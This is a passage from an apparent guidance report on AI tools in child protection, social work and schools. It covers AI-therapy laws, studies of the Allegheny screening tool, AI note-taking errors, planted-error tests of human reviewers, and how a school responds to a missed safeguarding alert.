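Some American states have gone further than device law and restricted AI therapy itself. One of the strictest laws took effect in Illinois in August 2025. It bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients, make therapeutic decisions by itself or produce treatment plans they haven't reviewed. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $10,000.

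Nevada's law, which took effect in July 2025, bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care and bars therapists from using AI to deliver care directly. It also prohibits public schools from using AI to perform the mental health duties of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. A Nevada school could probably still use software that alerts its counsellor, but would need legal advice before giving pupils a counselling chatbot.

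Utah regulates mental health chatbots but does not ban them. Since May 2025, its law has required them to disclose that they are AI, and has restricted advertising and the sale of users' health information. However, disclosure does little to help a suicidal 14-year-old who already knows that the chatbot is a machine.

State legislatures are still active in this area, so a clinic should check the current text before relying on any of these laws. The laws work best against products marketed as therapy. They are much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that is not advertised as a therapist, although teenagers may use it for the same conversations.

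Banning AI therapy also doesn't give children access to a human therapist. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites figures showing that four in ten American teenagers with a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health care. Illinois allows licensed therapists to use AI for paperwork, so they can spend the time saved with patients. That would help some of those teenagers, provided that employers subtract the time therapists need to check the paperwork when they calculate the time saved.

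## Supervising AI used by social workers and special needs staff

Clinicians who sign AI-written notes have usually met the patient, but social workers and special needs staff often act on documents about children they have never met. An error in such a document can therefore affect later decisions before anyone notices it.

### How a tool can harm a child who never uses it

A tool used by staff affects a child through what adults write down and decide. Suppose a social worker visits the mother of a pupil at the invented school, and the software that summarises the visit wrongly records that the mother mentioned suicidal thoughts. The social worker pastes the summary into the council's records. Six months later, a colleague who doesn't know the family reads it, takes the remark as fact and recommends an investigation. The pupil has never seen the software, and the council may have deleted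 the recording that would disprove the remark.

A tool can also lead staff to do too little. If staff close a case because of a low risk score, or a draft plan leaves out a therapy, the child goes without help.

To find either kind of error, staff have to compare the output with something the software didn't produce, such as the original phone call, their own notes of the visit or a specialist's report. They can't find these errors by checking whether the output reads well.

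### A risk score for child protection calls

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. It was the first tool of its kind in child welfare, according to the county's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener in the county recommends whether to investigate. State law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse, so the tool matters only for the other reports, most of which allege neglect. Screeners could already look up a family's history in the county's records. But *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) explains that they had little guidance on how to use it and never learned what happened to the families afterwards.

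*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes how the first version worked. One statistical model estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. Another estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. Each model gave every child in the report a score from 1 to 20. Staff saw only the highest score, so they couldn't tell a family with only one high score from a family whose scores were all high.

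The screener spoke to the caller, gathered information, made a recommendation and only then ran the tool. A supervisor saw both the recommendation and the score, and made the final decision. If any child's foster care score was 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". Supervisors could still refuse to investigate if they documented their reasons, and they did so for 21% of the children with this label.

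### What workers did when the scores were wrong

For more than a year, some of the scores shown to staff were wrong. A fault in the database queries returned zeros where a family had a record, and other details changed as cases developed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used these errors to examine whether staff would follow a wrong score. It compared recalculated scores with those shown to staff for 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

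Staff were clearly paying attention to the tool. After the launch, the county still investigated about 45% of reports, but it chose different ones. It investigated 71% of the cases that the corrected scores would have labelled mandatory, up from 58% before the launch.

The screeners didn't follow the displayed score blindly, though. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners had noticed real signs of risk that the displayed score had missed.

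Staff were not as good at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, and 57% of those that had the label only by mistake. Some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons, but the wrong label probably led to some unnecessary visits.

The study was retrospective, so it can't prove why staff caught the errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners still had the phone call and the original records, and had learned the job without a score. They ask whether people hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, gives some reason for doubt, because less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made decisions before the tool arrived. An agency that loses its experienced screeners may therefore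 lose some of its protection against a faulty score, even if its written procedure stays the same.

### Whether workers or the tool widened racial gaps

Cheng and colleagues compared the county's actual decisions with what would have happened if the software alone had selected cases for investigation, choosing every case that scored 15 or more. The software would have selected 71% of the Black children and 51% of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. When people made the decisions, the gap was 9 points.

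The county then sent the team a cleaner dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in their *Extended Analysis* and got gaps of 17.9 points for the software alone and 7.1 points for staff using it. The main finding held. The team had also originally found the software more accurate than the workers, but with the new data it was slightly less accurate, so they no longer draw a conclusion either way.

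The team also watched and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors, who said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limits. GroupLens' account of the study (2022) describes one worker who disregarded a parent's prison sentence from ten years earlier because it had no bearing on the present report, a judgement that a model that counts criminal records can't easily make.

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the software to decide alone. They instead compare decisions before and after the launch, using nearly 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, reports about Black children were about 11 points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, mostly among the highest-scoring cases, where investigation was the default. Screeners also became more consistent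 with one another.

The researchers also found fewer missed cases. They counted a case as missed if the county didn't investigate and a child from the report entered foster care within six months. The rate fell from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children. This is the best evidence that the tool helped, but two of the three researchers disclose that they built it and still work with the county.

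The two studies answer different questions and can both be right. The tool may have limited the effect of some screeners' bias, while other screeners corrected the tool. The size of the benefit is less certain. In Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data, the gap barely changed, from 7.8 points before the launch to 7.1 after it. They counted children over about three and a half years, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports over almost ten.

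A later evaluation by Stanford University researchers offers similar but inconclusive evidence. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), the county's summary, lists a 32% reduction in the racial gap in investigations but marks it as not statistically significant. Part of the evaluation period also fell during the COVID-19 pandemic.

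The county also cites a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado. *Better Together?* (2025) found that showing workers the score reduced unwarranted racial differences in investigations among low-risk children. A randomised trial is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but only 4% of the children in the Colorado system were Black, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues.

### The objections of families and critics

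Lauren and Andrew Hackney, who have developmental disabilities, took their baby daughter to hospital because she was refusing to eat. The county removed her from their care. The Associated Press reported that more than a year later, at age two, she was still in foster care, and her parents wondered whether the tool had singled them out because of their disabilities.

Their lawyer complained to the US Justice Department, and filed or helped with complaints for two other families, one affected by mental illness and one by addiction. The lawyer told the ABA Journal that the department opened an investigation in February 2023. The department doesn't appear to have published an outcome.

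Nobody outside the county can say whether the score affected the Hackneys' case. The investigators who visit families don't see it, and a court has to approve a removal. But families are much less likely to lose a child if the county never investigates them, so a biased score could still do harm by influencing that decision. The Associated Press found that influential tools of this kind specifically flag whether parents have disabilities. The research on racial gaps doesn't resolve this concern, because a tool can treat Black and white families more equally and still be unfair to disabled parents.

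Another problem is what the score measures. The county describes it on its web page as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm within two years", but according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the model predicts whether a court will remove the child from home. Removal is not the same as harm. Some children suffer harm that no agency discovers, and if courts have removed children from disabled parents too readily in the past, a model that predicts removals will learn to predict more of them.

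Erin Dalton, the county's director of human services, defends the tool by arguing that staff make some 14,000 to 16,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information", in comments republished by the NCJA, an American criminal justice association. This is a serious argument, since screeners without a score have biases too. It supports giving screeners better information, but it doesn't show that what they most need is a prediction of foster care.

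### The tool since then, and how to check a score

Allegheny County still uses the tool but has changed the model several times. In November 2018, it stopped using public assistance records, which had raised concerns that asking for help could count against a family.

Staff no longer see the score itself in the most extreme cases. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screen shows a high-risk notice, and a supervisor has to approve any decision not to investigate. If the score is below 11 and every child is at least 12, the screen shows a recommendation not to investigate, but staff may investigate without approval. These rules are sensible precautions against missing a child at risk, but they make it easier to start an unnecessary investigation than to avoid one.

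A screener with such a tool should check the score against the phone call and the underlying records. The screener should confirm that the records belong to the right adults and that those adults still live with the child, and should consider how old the events are and what the caller saw this week that no database contains. If the invented school's safeguarding lead rang about the pupil whose stepfather had hit him with a belt, the most important fact would be in the call, not in the data. Pennsylvania handles this well by sending allegations of abuse straight to an investigator, whatever the score.

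The screener should also write down their own view before seeing the score, as Allegheny's staff did. They should give a short reason whether they agree with the score or overrule it, because agreeing would always be less work if only overruling required a reason.

### Transcription tools in social work

British social workers are much more likely to encounter AI in tools that record and transcribe a conversation, then draft a case note, care plan or statutory assessment from it. One such product was already in use at 85 local authorities in early 2025, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*.

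In research published by Social Work England, the profession's regulator, 83% of respondents thought AI could reduce paperwork, while fewer than half were optimistic about its ability to help with decisions or identify risk. But even a note-taking tool can influence decisions and how risk is identified, because the next person to make a decision will rely on the notes.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 social workers and senior managers for a report published in February 2026. Many had less paperwork and more time for the people in their care, but others gained little. In its commentary on the report, CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation, notes that local forms, poor training and managers' demands could turn the time saved into more work.

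The tools also made serious mistakes, including reporting suicidal thoughts that nobody had expressed. Everyone agreed that the social worker had to approve the draft and remained accountable for it, but not on what approval involved. Some social workers spent an hour checking the draft, while others skimmed it in minutes and pasted it into the case management system.

The interviews can't show how common either habit is or how many errors get through, and they weren't confined to children's services. But they cast doubt on councils' claims about time saved. Suppose, for illustration, that writing up a visit takes 90 minutes by hand and checking an AI draft properly takes 60. A careful social worker saves 30 minutes, while one who skims the draft for five minutes saves 85. If a council reports only the average saving, careless checking will look like efficiency. Government Transformation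 says most councils' evaluations concentrated on productivity.

Training was patchy too. The British Association of Social Workers article *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that some staff told the researchers they hadn't had enough training to benefit from the tools, and some worried that the software removed their professional judgement and voice from the record. In the United States, a Moritz Center for Societal Impact (2026) survey of 1,179 social workers similarly found AI becoming routine with little clear guidance.

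A social worker should check a draft on the day of the visit, while the conversation is still fresh. The recording is the best source for what people said, so the council has to keep it until someone has finished checking. Few people have time to replay an hour of audio, but they can replay the parts that matter most:

- every statement about violence, self-harm, drugs or a child's safety
- who said it, since software can confuse a mother with a grandmother
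- words such as "not" and "never"
- anything that the draft presents as the child's own words

The recording doesn't capture what the social worker saw, such as an empty fridge, a bruise, or a boy who looked at his stepfather before answering each question. The social worker has to add these details from notes or memory, and a fluent draft makes it easy to forget that they are missing. Where it is safe, the family should also read the factual parts, because they are well placed to notice a wrong name or date.

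Some families shouldn't be recorded. Social workers told the institute that recording could be difficult for people with certain health conditions or bad memories of police interviews. If recording makes a parent say less, even an accurate transcript will contain little useful information.

### Unapproved chatbots and the power to act

The checks above depend on managers knowing that staff are using AI. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) found that they often don't. The team, from the universities of Sheffield and Oxford, interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and people from charities and similar organisations between June and August 2025. The interviews covered AI in British councils, with support for children with SEND as the case study.

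Interviewees said council staff were using ChatGPT "secretly" and putting internal case notes into it. One reported more than a thousand council users a month, though traffic figures don't show what people typed. Another said practitioners were pasting sensitive information about children into general-purpose chatbots. Government guidance forbids this, but one council's policy was long, full of jargon and hard to find.

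Secret use of AI breaches privacy and prevents oversight. A manager who doesn't know that software wrote an assessment has no reason to check it for invented facts, and staff who fear punishment won't mention that they used AI when an error comes to light.

A ban alone is unlikely to work. Several interviewees thought that staff found their own tools because cautious institutions were slow to act. That is plausible, although some of them had an interest in wider use of AI. A council would do better to provide an approved tool, put its rules on one page with examples of what staff may and may not enter, and require a note on every document that AI helped to write. It should also let staff report past use without automatic punishment, so that someone can correct the records.

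Interviewees said that a few specialist companies dominate the market and that councils are "at the mercy of vendors" when they want an approved tool changed. A caseworker may therefore have to correct the same omission in document after document.

Lyu and colleagues use "liability mismatch" for the gap between the people formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or ability to act. A special needs coordinator may have to answer to parents for a plan written with software that the council bought, a supplier configured and the coordinator can't switch off. This is close to Elish's "moral crumple zone". The remedy is to give a named person at the council the power to stop the tool's use.

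The study's clearest example of a person preventing harm involved Microsoft's Copilot. A social worker used it to summarise an assessment, read the result and found that it described "something completely different". The interviewee said that without this check, the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan. The story is second-hand, and the interviewee didn't say that the case concerned a child. But it shows why someone who knows the original assessment should check the summary, since a colleague with only the summary would have nothing to compare it with.

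Seventeen interviews can't measure how often any of this happens, and Lyu and colleagues present their findings as illustrative.

### Plans for disabled children

In England, the council writes a child's Education, Health and Care Plan using advice from the family, the school and specialists. It must then secure the special educational provision in the plan, so the wording matters. A parent can insist on "30 minutes a week with a speech and language therapist" much more easily than on "access to support".

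Drafting tools could help tired staff produce plans of a consistent standard, as some interviewees hoped. But they could also make the plans too similar, when the law requires a plan for the individual child. One interviewee said parents' biggest fear was "that the nuance of their child will be lost" and all the plans would look alike. This warning carries some weight because the interviewee was a consultant who had designed an AI drafting tool and thought that not using AI was the greater risk.

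Good evidence on these tools is scarce, and the interview study didn't test any plans for handling errors. Until someone tests such a plan, a council should assume that drafts contain the kinds of mistakes already seen in other AI summaries, and check every draft in full.

Suppose the council is preparing a plan for a 13-year-old at the invented school who is autistic and has a language disorder. A caseworker puts the reports into an approved tool, which drafts the plan. The table shows five problems in the draft, all invented for this example.

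| Draft plan | Original source | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| "Regular access to speech and language support" | Therapist's report: 30 minutes a week, one to one, with a qualified therapist | Restore the time, the frequency and the therapist |
| "Prefers to work alone" | Pupil's statement: he likes working with one friend but hates big groups | Use the pupil's own words |
| "Reading age of 9 years 2 months" | School records: this result is two years old, and the latest is 10 years 8 months | Use the latest result, with its date |
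| "History of aggression towards staff" | Behaviour log: he once pushed past a teacher to leave a noisy room | Delete the claim, and describe his need for a quiet way out |
| Nothing about lunchtimes | Parents' statement: he skips lunch because the canteen is too loud | Add the need and the support to meet it |

The caseworker has to check in both directions. Looking up each of the draft's statements in the reports would reveal the first four problems but not the missing lunches. To find those, the caseworker also has to check that every need and recommendation in the reports appears in the plan. If the draft contains 50 statements and the reports contain 30 needs and recommendations, checking them all at a minute each takes 80 minutes. A manager who allows half an hour has in effect decided that the caseworker will check less than half of them.

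Caseworkers don't have the authority to make some changes. If the council wants to provide less therapy than the therapist recommended, someone with the authority to decide that should do so openly and give a reason. Nobody should let vaguer wording from the software reduce the therapy by accident.

Next, the school's special needs coordinator reads the draft with the pupil's name covered. If the draft could describe any autistic 13-year-old, it needs more detail about this pupil. The coordinator can ask for changes but can't make them, so the caseworker should reply to each request in writing.

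The pupil and his parents then get the draft, copies of the reports it was based on, and a note saying that AI helped to write it. They are likely to notice the canteen but may miss that a weekly session has become "regular access", because the phrase sounds generous. Someone should therefore go through the support with them line by line. If the pupil were in care, the council might be acting as his parent as well as writing his plan. His foster carer and the coordinator should then both compare the draft with the reports, since there may be no parent to object.

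## Testing whether human oversight works

Checks on a draft plan protect the pupil only if reviewers notice what is wrong with it. To find out whether they would, an institution has to test them on outputs it knows are wrong.

### The case against relying on human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some tell staff to use their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that they all assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

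Much of the research Green reviews suggests that people overseeing a tool can't judge when it is wrong. Police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overruled risk scores, typically for the worse, by detaining people whom the score recommended releasing. Explanations of how a tool reached its answer sometimes made people trust wrong answers more. Oversight is difficult partly because organisations usually buy a tool that predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong.

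Green also argues that a promise of human review makes a bad tool look safe to use and shifts the blame when it fails. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The investigation was poor, but the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the investigators hadn't chosen it.

Green wants institutions to prove that oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would have to explain in writing why the tool suits the decision and show that people can oversee it. The agency would test the arrangement in simulations, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the tool, and keep monitoring it after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green would ban some tools because even perfect oversight would not make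 them acceptable.

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement about one output at the moment it appears. The criticism therefore applies to a social worker approving a summary or a safeguarding lead reading an alert. It applies much less to a school's decision to switch off its AI tutor's memory, which is closer to the institutional control that Green recommends.

### The evidence that oversight can work

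In the Colorado child protection trial described in *Better Together?*, teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly selected families, they could also see a foster care risk score like Allegheny County's. The trial followed 4,681 children and used hospital records to measure harm.

When the score was available, children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families, about 30%. The teams didn't simply pick the children with the highest scores. Notes of their discussions suggest that the score freed them from searching old records and let them concentrate on what had changed in the family. Most of the benefit came in complicated cases.

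This is impressive evidence that professionals can use an imperfect tool well, but it isn't a direct test of whether they catch its errors. The law didn't allow the score alone to decide, so the researchers had to estimate what would have happened if it had. Under assumptions that favoured the score, children still did slightly better when people made the decisions, but the difference could have been due to chance. The trial is also part of a research programme co-led by the tool's developer.

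Green and the defenders of oversight disagree mainly about what to assume in places where oversight hasn't been tested. Green accepts that staff in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores, and would allow a tool backed by a trial like Colorado's. But Colorado's teams had colleagues to argue with and information that the score left out, while a deputy safeguarding lead in a school may read alerts alone between lessons.

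A study could settle much of this by giving ordinary staff with ordinary workloads the same tool, with errors known to the researchers, under several oversight arrangements. Green's presumption against oversight would be too strict if staff caught most of the errors under most arrangements, and right if only well-staffed teams did.

Until someone runs that study, Green's rule is the better one for tools used with vulnerable children, because testing takes a school some hours of staff time, while misplaced trust in its reviewers could seriously harm a child. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, likewise treats human review as a control that needs direct evaluation like any other.

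### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Researchers usually study automation bias by putting errors into an AI's advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six fictional patients. The doctors had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

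Half of the doctors received suggestions with serious errors in three of the six cases. Their training did not make them safe reviewers of these suggestions. They scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half of their cases contained errors, so the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large.

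Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce doctors' over-reliance on AI advice in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All 72 doctors received wrong advice in three of six cases. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The result is evidence that better design helps, but because the same doctors saw both additions, it's unclear which one made the difference. A school should be careful about copying the traffic light, because if all the models misread the same slang, a green light will falsely reassure the reviewer about a worrying message.

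The largest experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports on carbon emissions. The workers caught 82% of simple slips, such as a mistaken digit, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of a table, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

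Half of the workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half. Offering a bonus to the most accurate workers made no consistent difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

Experience makes people less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

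Real clinics provide some contrary evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who didn't and found no differences, which suggests the doctors were not just copying the AI. But the researchers didn't plant any errors, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught one.

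### Whether reviewers correct discrimination

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The participants were 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task.

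One group decided without AI advice. A second got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. With the discriminatory AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

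They didn't follow either AI closely, though. Even when its recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as aversion to the algorithm, since people overrode it partly to suit their own preferences. In another hiring experiment, reported in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, people chose the candidates favoured by a severely biased AI about 90% of the time. Reviewers can pass on a tool's bias whether they agree with it nearly always or only slightly more than half the time.

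In follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance, monitoring results regularly, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

### How far the results apply to children

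Only the Colorado trial involved decisions about children, and none of these experiments involved a safeguarding lead reading a pupil's messages to a chatbot. The percentages therefore can't predict how well a school's reviewers will perform. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

Some of the patterns probably carry over. Reviewers are likely to miss errors that take judgement to recognise, such as an overlooked hint of abuse, more often than obvious ones. They will probably correct less when corrections take more work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

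Reviewers who see mostly false alerts are also tempted to dismiss a real one. Most of these experiments didn't test that temptation. The doctors instead had to resist advice that sounded convincing.

### How to run a planted-error test

A planted error is a mistake that the tester deliberately puts into a tool's output to see whether reviewers catch it. A mock alert is an invented message sent through the real alert system. There seem to be no published tests of this kind in schools, so the procedure below adapts the experiments above.

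1. **Announce the programme.** The head teacher tells reviewers that tests will run this half-term, but not when or which items are planted. The results should lead to changes in the system, not go into anyone's appraisal. Staff must treat every alert as real until the person running the test, the controller, tells them otherwise.
2. **Write the items.** Someone who isn't a reviewer writes them, and two safeguarding specialists from outside the school agree on the right answers in advance. Some items should contain no error, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get full marks. The messages should imitate different pupils, hints included, as in the staff trial before purchase.
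3. **Keep the test contained.** Every message comes from an invented pupil with a dummy account, and the only phone number on that pupil's record rings the controller. The supplier blocks these accounts from contacting parents, night cover, social care or the police, and the controller checks the block before starting. If a message might make someone dial 999 at once, the controller sits beside the reviewer and stops the exercise before the call.
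4. **Protect real pupils.** Another trained person covers real alerts during a mock one, and the controller ends the test if a real emergency arises. Afterwards the controller removes every planted item, ticking each off a numbered list.
5. **Record the results.** The controller notes what each reviewer did with each item, and when.

A school that can't guarantee the third step should run the test on paper. A council testing AI-written case notes should use invented families in a copy of its system, so no planted error ends up in a real file.

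| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Planted errors that reviewers corrected, divided by all planted errors |
| False correction rate | Correct outputs that reviewers wrongly changed, divided by all correct outputs |
| Response time | Minutes from the alert's arrival to the right action, including the slowest case |
| Results by pupil group | The same three figures for pupils with SEND, pupils still learning English and others |

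Response time should be measured until somebody acts on the alert, rather than just opens it. In Baltimore County, staff cancelled the false gun alert within minutes, but armed police still came. Reading time is also a poor guide to quality. In the study by Beck and colleagues, workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they got it right or wrong, although slower workers did somewhat better once the analysis adjusted for other differences.

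Gaube and colleagues distinguish between detecting an error and taking over when a system fails. Planted errors test only detection, so the invented school also asks a reviewer once a term to suspend the tutor for a dummy account without the supplier's help.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Over six weeks, the school mixes 120 test alerts into the normal queue, and one of its two reviewers reads each alert. The software has labelled all of them "same day". The label is right for 60 of them. Each of the other 60 contains a message that needs urgent action, such as a hint that a pupil is afraid of what will happen at home that afternoon. The governors have set a target of catching 90% of these wrong labels.

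The reviewers raise 42 of the 60 to urgent, a detection rate of 70%. They also raise six of the correctly labelled alerts, a false correction rate of 10%. Because 60 is a small sample, the school calculates a 95% interval, a range of detection rates reasonably compatible with the result. One standard method, the Wilson interval, is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

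Here *p* is 0.70, *n* is 60 and *z* is 1.96, which gives a range of roughly 57% to 80%.

The whole range is below 90%, so the school can conclude that its reviewers missed the target and weren't just unlucky. They may not catch 70% of real errors, though, because the planted messages may be easier or harder than real ones, and reviewers who know a test is under way may be more alert than usual. The calculation also treats the 60 results as independent, although the same two people produced them all.

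The results by group are more useful for deciding what to fix:

| Messages written in the style of | Errors caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils with SEND | 10 of 20 (50%) | 30% to 70% |
| Other pupils | 32 of 40 (80%) | 65% to 90% |

The two ranges overlap slightly, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The school should still act on the gap now, because the remedy needs few resources and a larger test would take months.

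### What the school should change

Telling reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to be enough. Green cites evidence that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. The school makes three changes to the work itself:

- Reviewers choose their own level for each alert before the software's label appears. Green points to experiments in which making a first decision unaided improved people's use of algorithms.
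- Raising an alert takes one click, and the reviewer adds the reason afterwards. This removes the kind of extra effort that discouraged Beck and colleagues' workers.
- A member of staff who knows how pupils with SEND write joins the review of their alerts.

The controller also goes through the 18 missed alerts with the two reviewers, who may be able to explain what misled them.

Until the retest, a second person reads every same-day alert. If two people each caught 70% of errors independently, together they would catch 1 − 0.3², or 91%. The real figure will be lower because they will often miss the same hints. With 40 same-day alerts a week at six minutes each, the second reading takes four hours a week. If the school can't spare the staff time, it should cut the hours of open conversation until the retest.

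The school retests after another six weeks, using new messages. After that, it tests once a year and whenever the supplier changes the model or the alert screen, the school changes a threshold, or a new reviewer starts.

A second test of the same size will detect only a large improvement. A rise from 42 to 51 messages caught out of 60 would be barely distinguishable from chance, and the reviewers would have to catch 59 for the whole interval to lie above 90%. Several schools could get a much narrower interval by sharing a bank of test messages and pooling their results, though each school would still need to look at its own figures.

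### Why the override rate says little

Many institutions will find it easier to count how often reviewers overrule the tool. This override rate mixes good corrections with bad ones:

override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × detection rate) + (share that are right × false correction rate)

Suppose that a second school runs the same test.

| | Invented school | Second school |
|---|---|---|
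| Errors caught | 42 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Correct labels wrongly changed | 6 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Override rate | 48 of 120 (40%) | 48 of 120 (40%) |

The second school's reviewers change 40% of the labels regardless of whether the labels are correct, so their decisions add only noise. The two schools look equally vigilant by override rate alone, because the rate is the same at both.

A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time, reviewers who catch every error will override it 2% of the time, but careless reviewers might override it just as often and pick the wrong cases. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is really automated. Frequent agreement is a reasonable cause for suspicion, but a target for overrides would encourage staff to change correct outputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues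 could judge the overrides in Allegheny County because they had recalculated the scores and knew which ones were wrong.

### Signs of oversight in name only

Some weaknesses are visible without a test. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) proposes questions for auditors, including whether more than one person oversees each case and whether reviewers' disagreements lead to changes in the system. Those questions and the evidence above suggest these warning signs:

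- reviewers approve nearly everything, and nobody knows how many outputs were wrong
- the log shows a few seconds for a case that takes minutes to read
- reviewers see the tool's summary but not the conversation or report behind it
- agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing takes a form or a manager's permission
- reviewers never learn what happened to the child afterwards
- staff report the same fault repeatedly and nobody fixes it
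- no reviewer has the power to stop the tool

The first two can have harmless explanations, such as a very accurate tool or a batch of simple cases, and a planted-error test will show whether they do. The last needs no test, because a reviewer who catches a dangerous reply but can't stop the tutor has to leave other pupils using it while the school waits for the supplier.

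## Handling incidents, complaints and legal claims

Even a well-trained reviewer can't act on a message they never see. Suppose that at 11.20 a.m. on a Tuesday in November, a 13-year-old at the invented school types "dad locked me out again last nite, slept in the shed" to the tutor. The tutor replies kindly and goes back to fractions, and no staff member sees an alert. On Wednesday night the father locks the pupil out again, and the pupil breaks a wrist climbing in through a window. On Thursday morning a friend tells a teacher.

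### What to do first

The order of the school's response matters. If staff start by arguing with the supplier, the pupil could spend another night in the shed.

1. Protect the child. The safeguarding lead speaks to the pupil and phones children's social care before anyone looks into the software.
2. Restrict the tool. The school switches off open conversation for everyone, because nobody knows yet why the alert failed. Multiple-choice quizzes can stay on.
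3. Preserve the evidence. Someone photographs the screens showing the alert contacts and thresholds before a helpful colleague corrects them. The school exports the conversation and tells the supplier in writing to stop routine deletion, and to get the developer to do the same.
4. Tell those who must know, including regulators where the law requires it, the school's insurer, and the family members who are safe to contact.
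5. Trace the cause, using the records rather than people's memories.
6. Put it right, first for the pupil and then for the system, and test the repair before switching open conversation back on.
7. Publish what other schools can learn.

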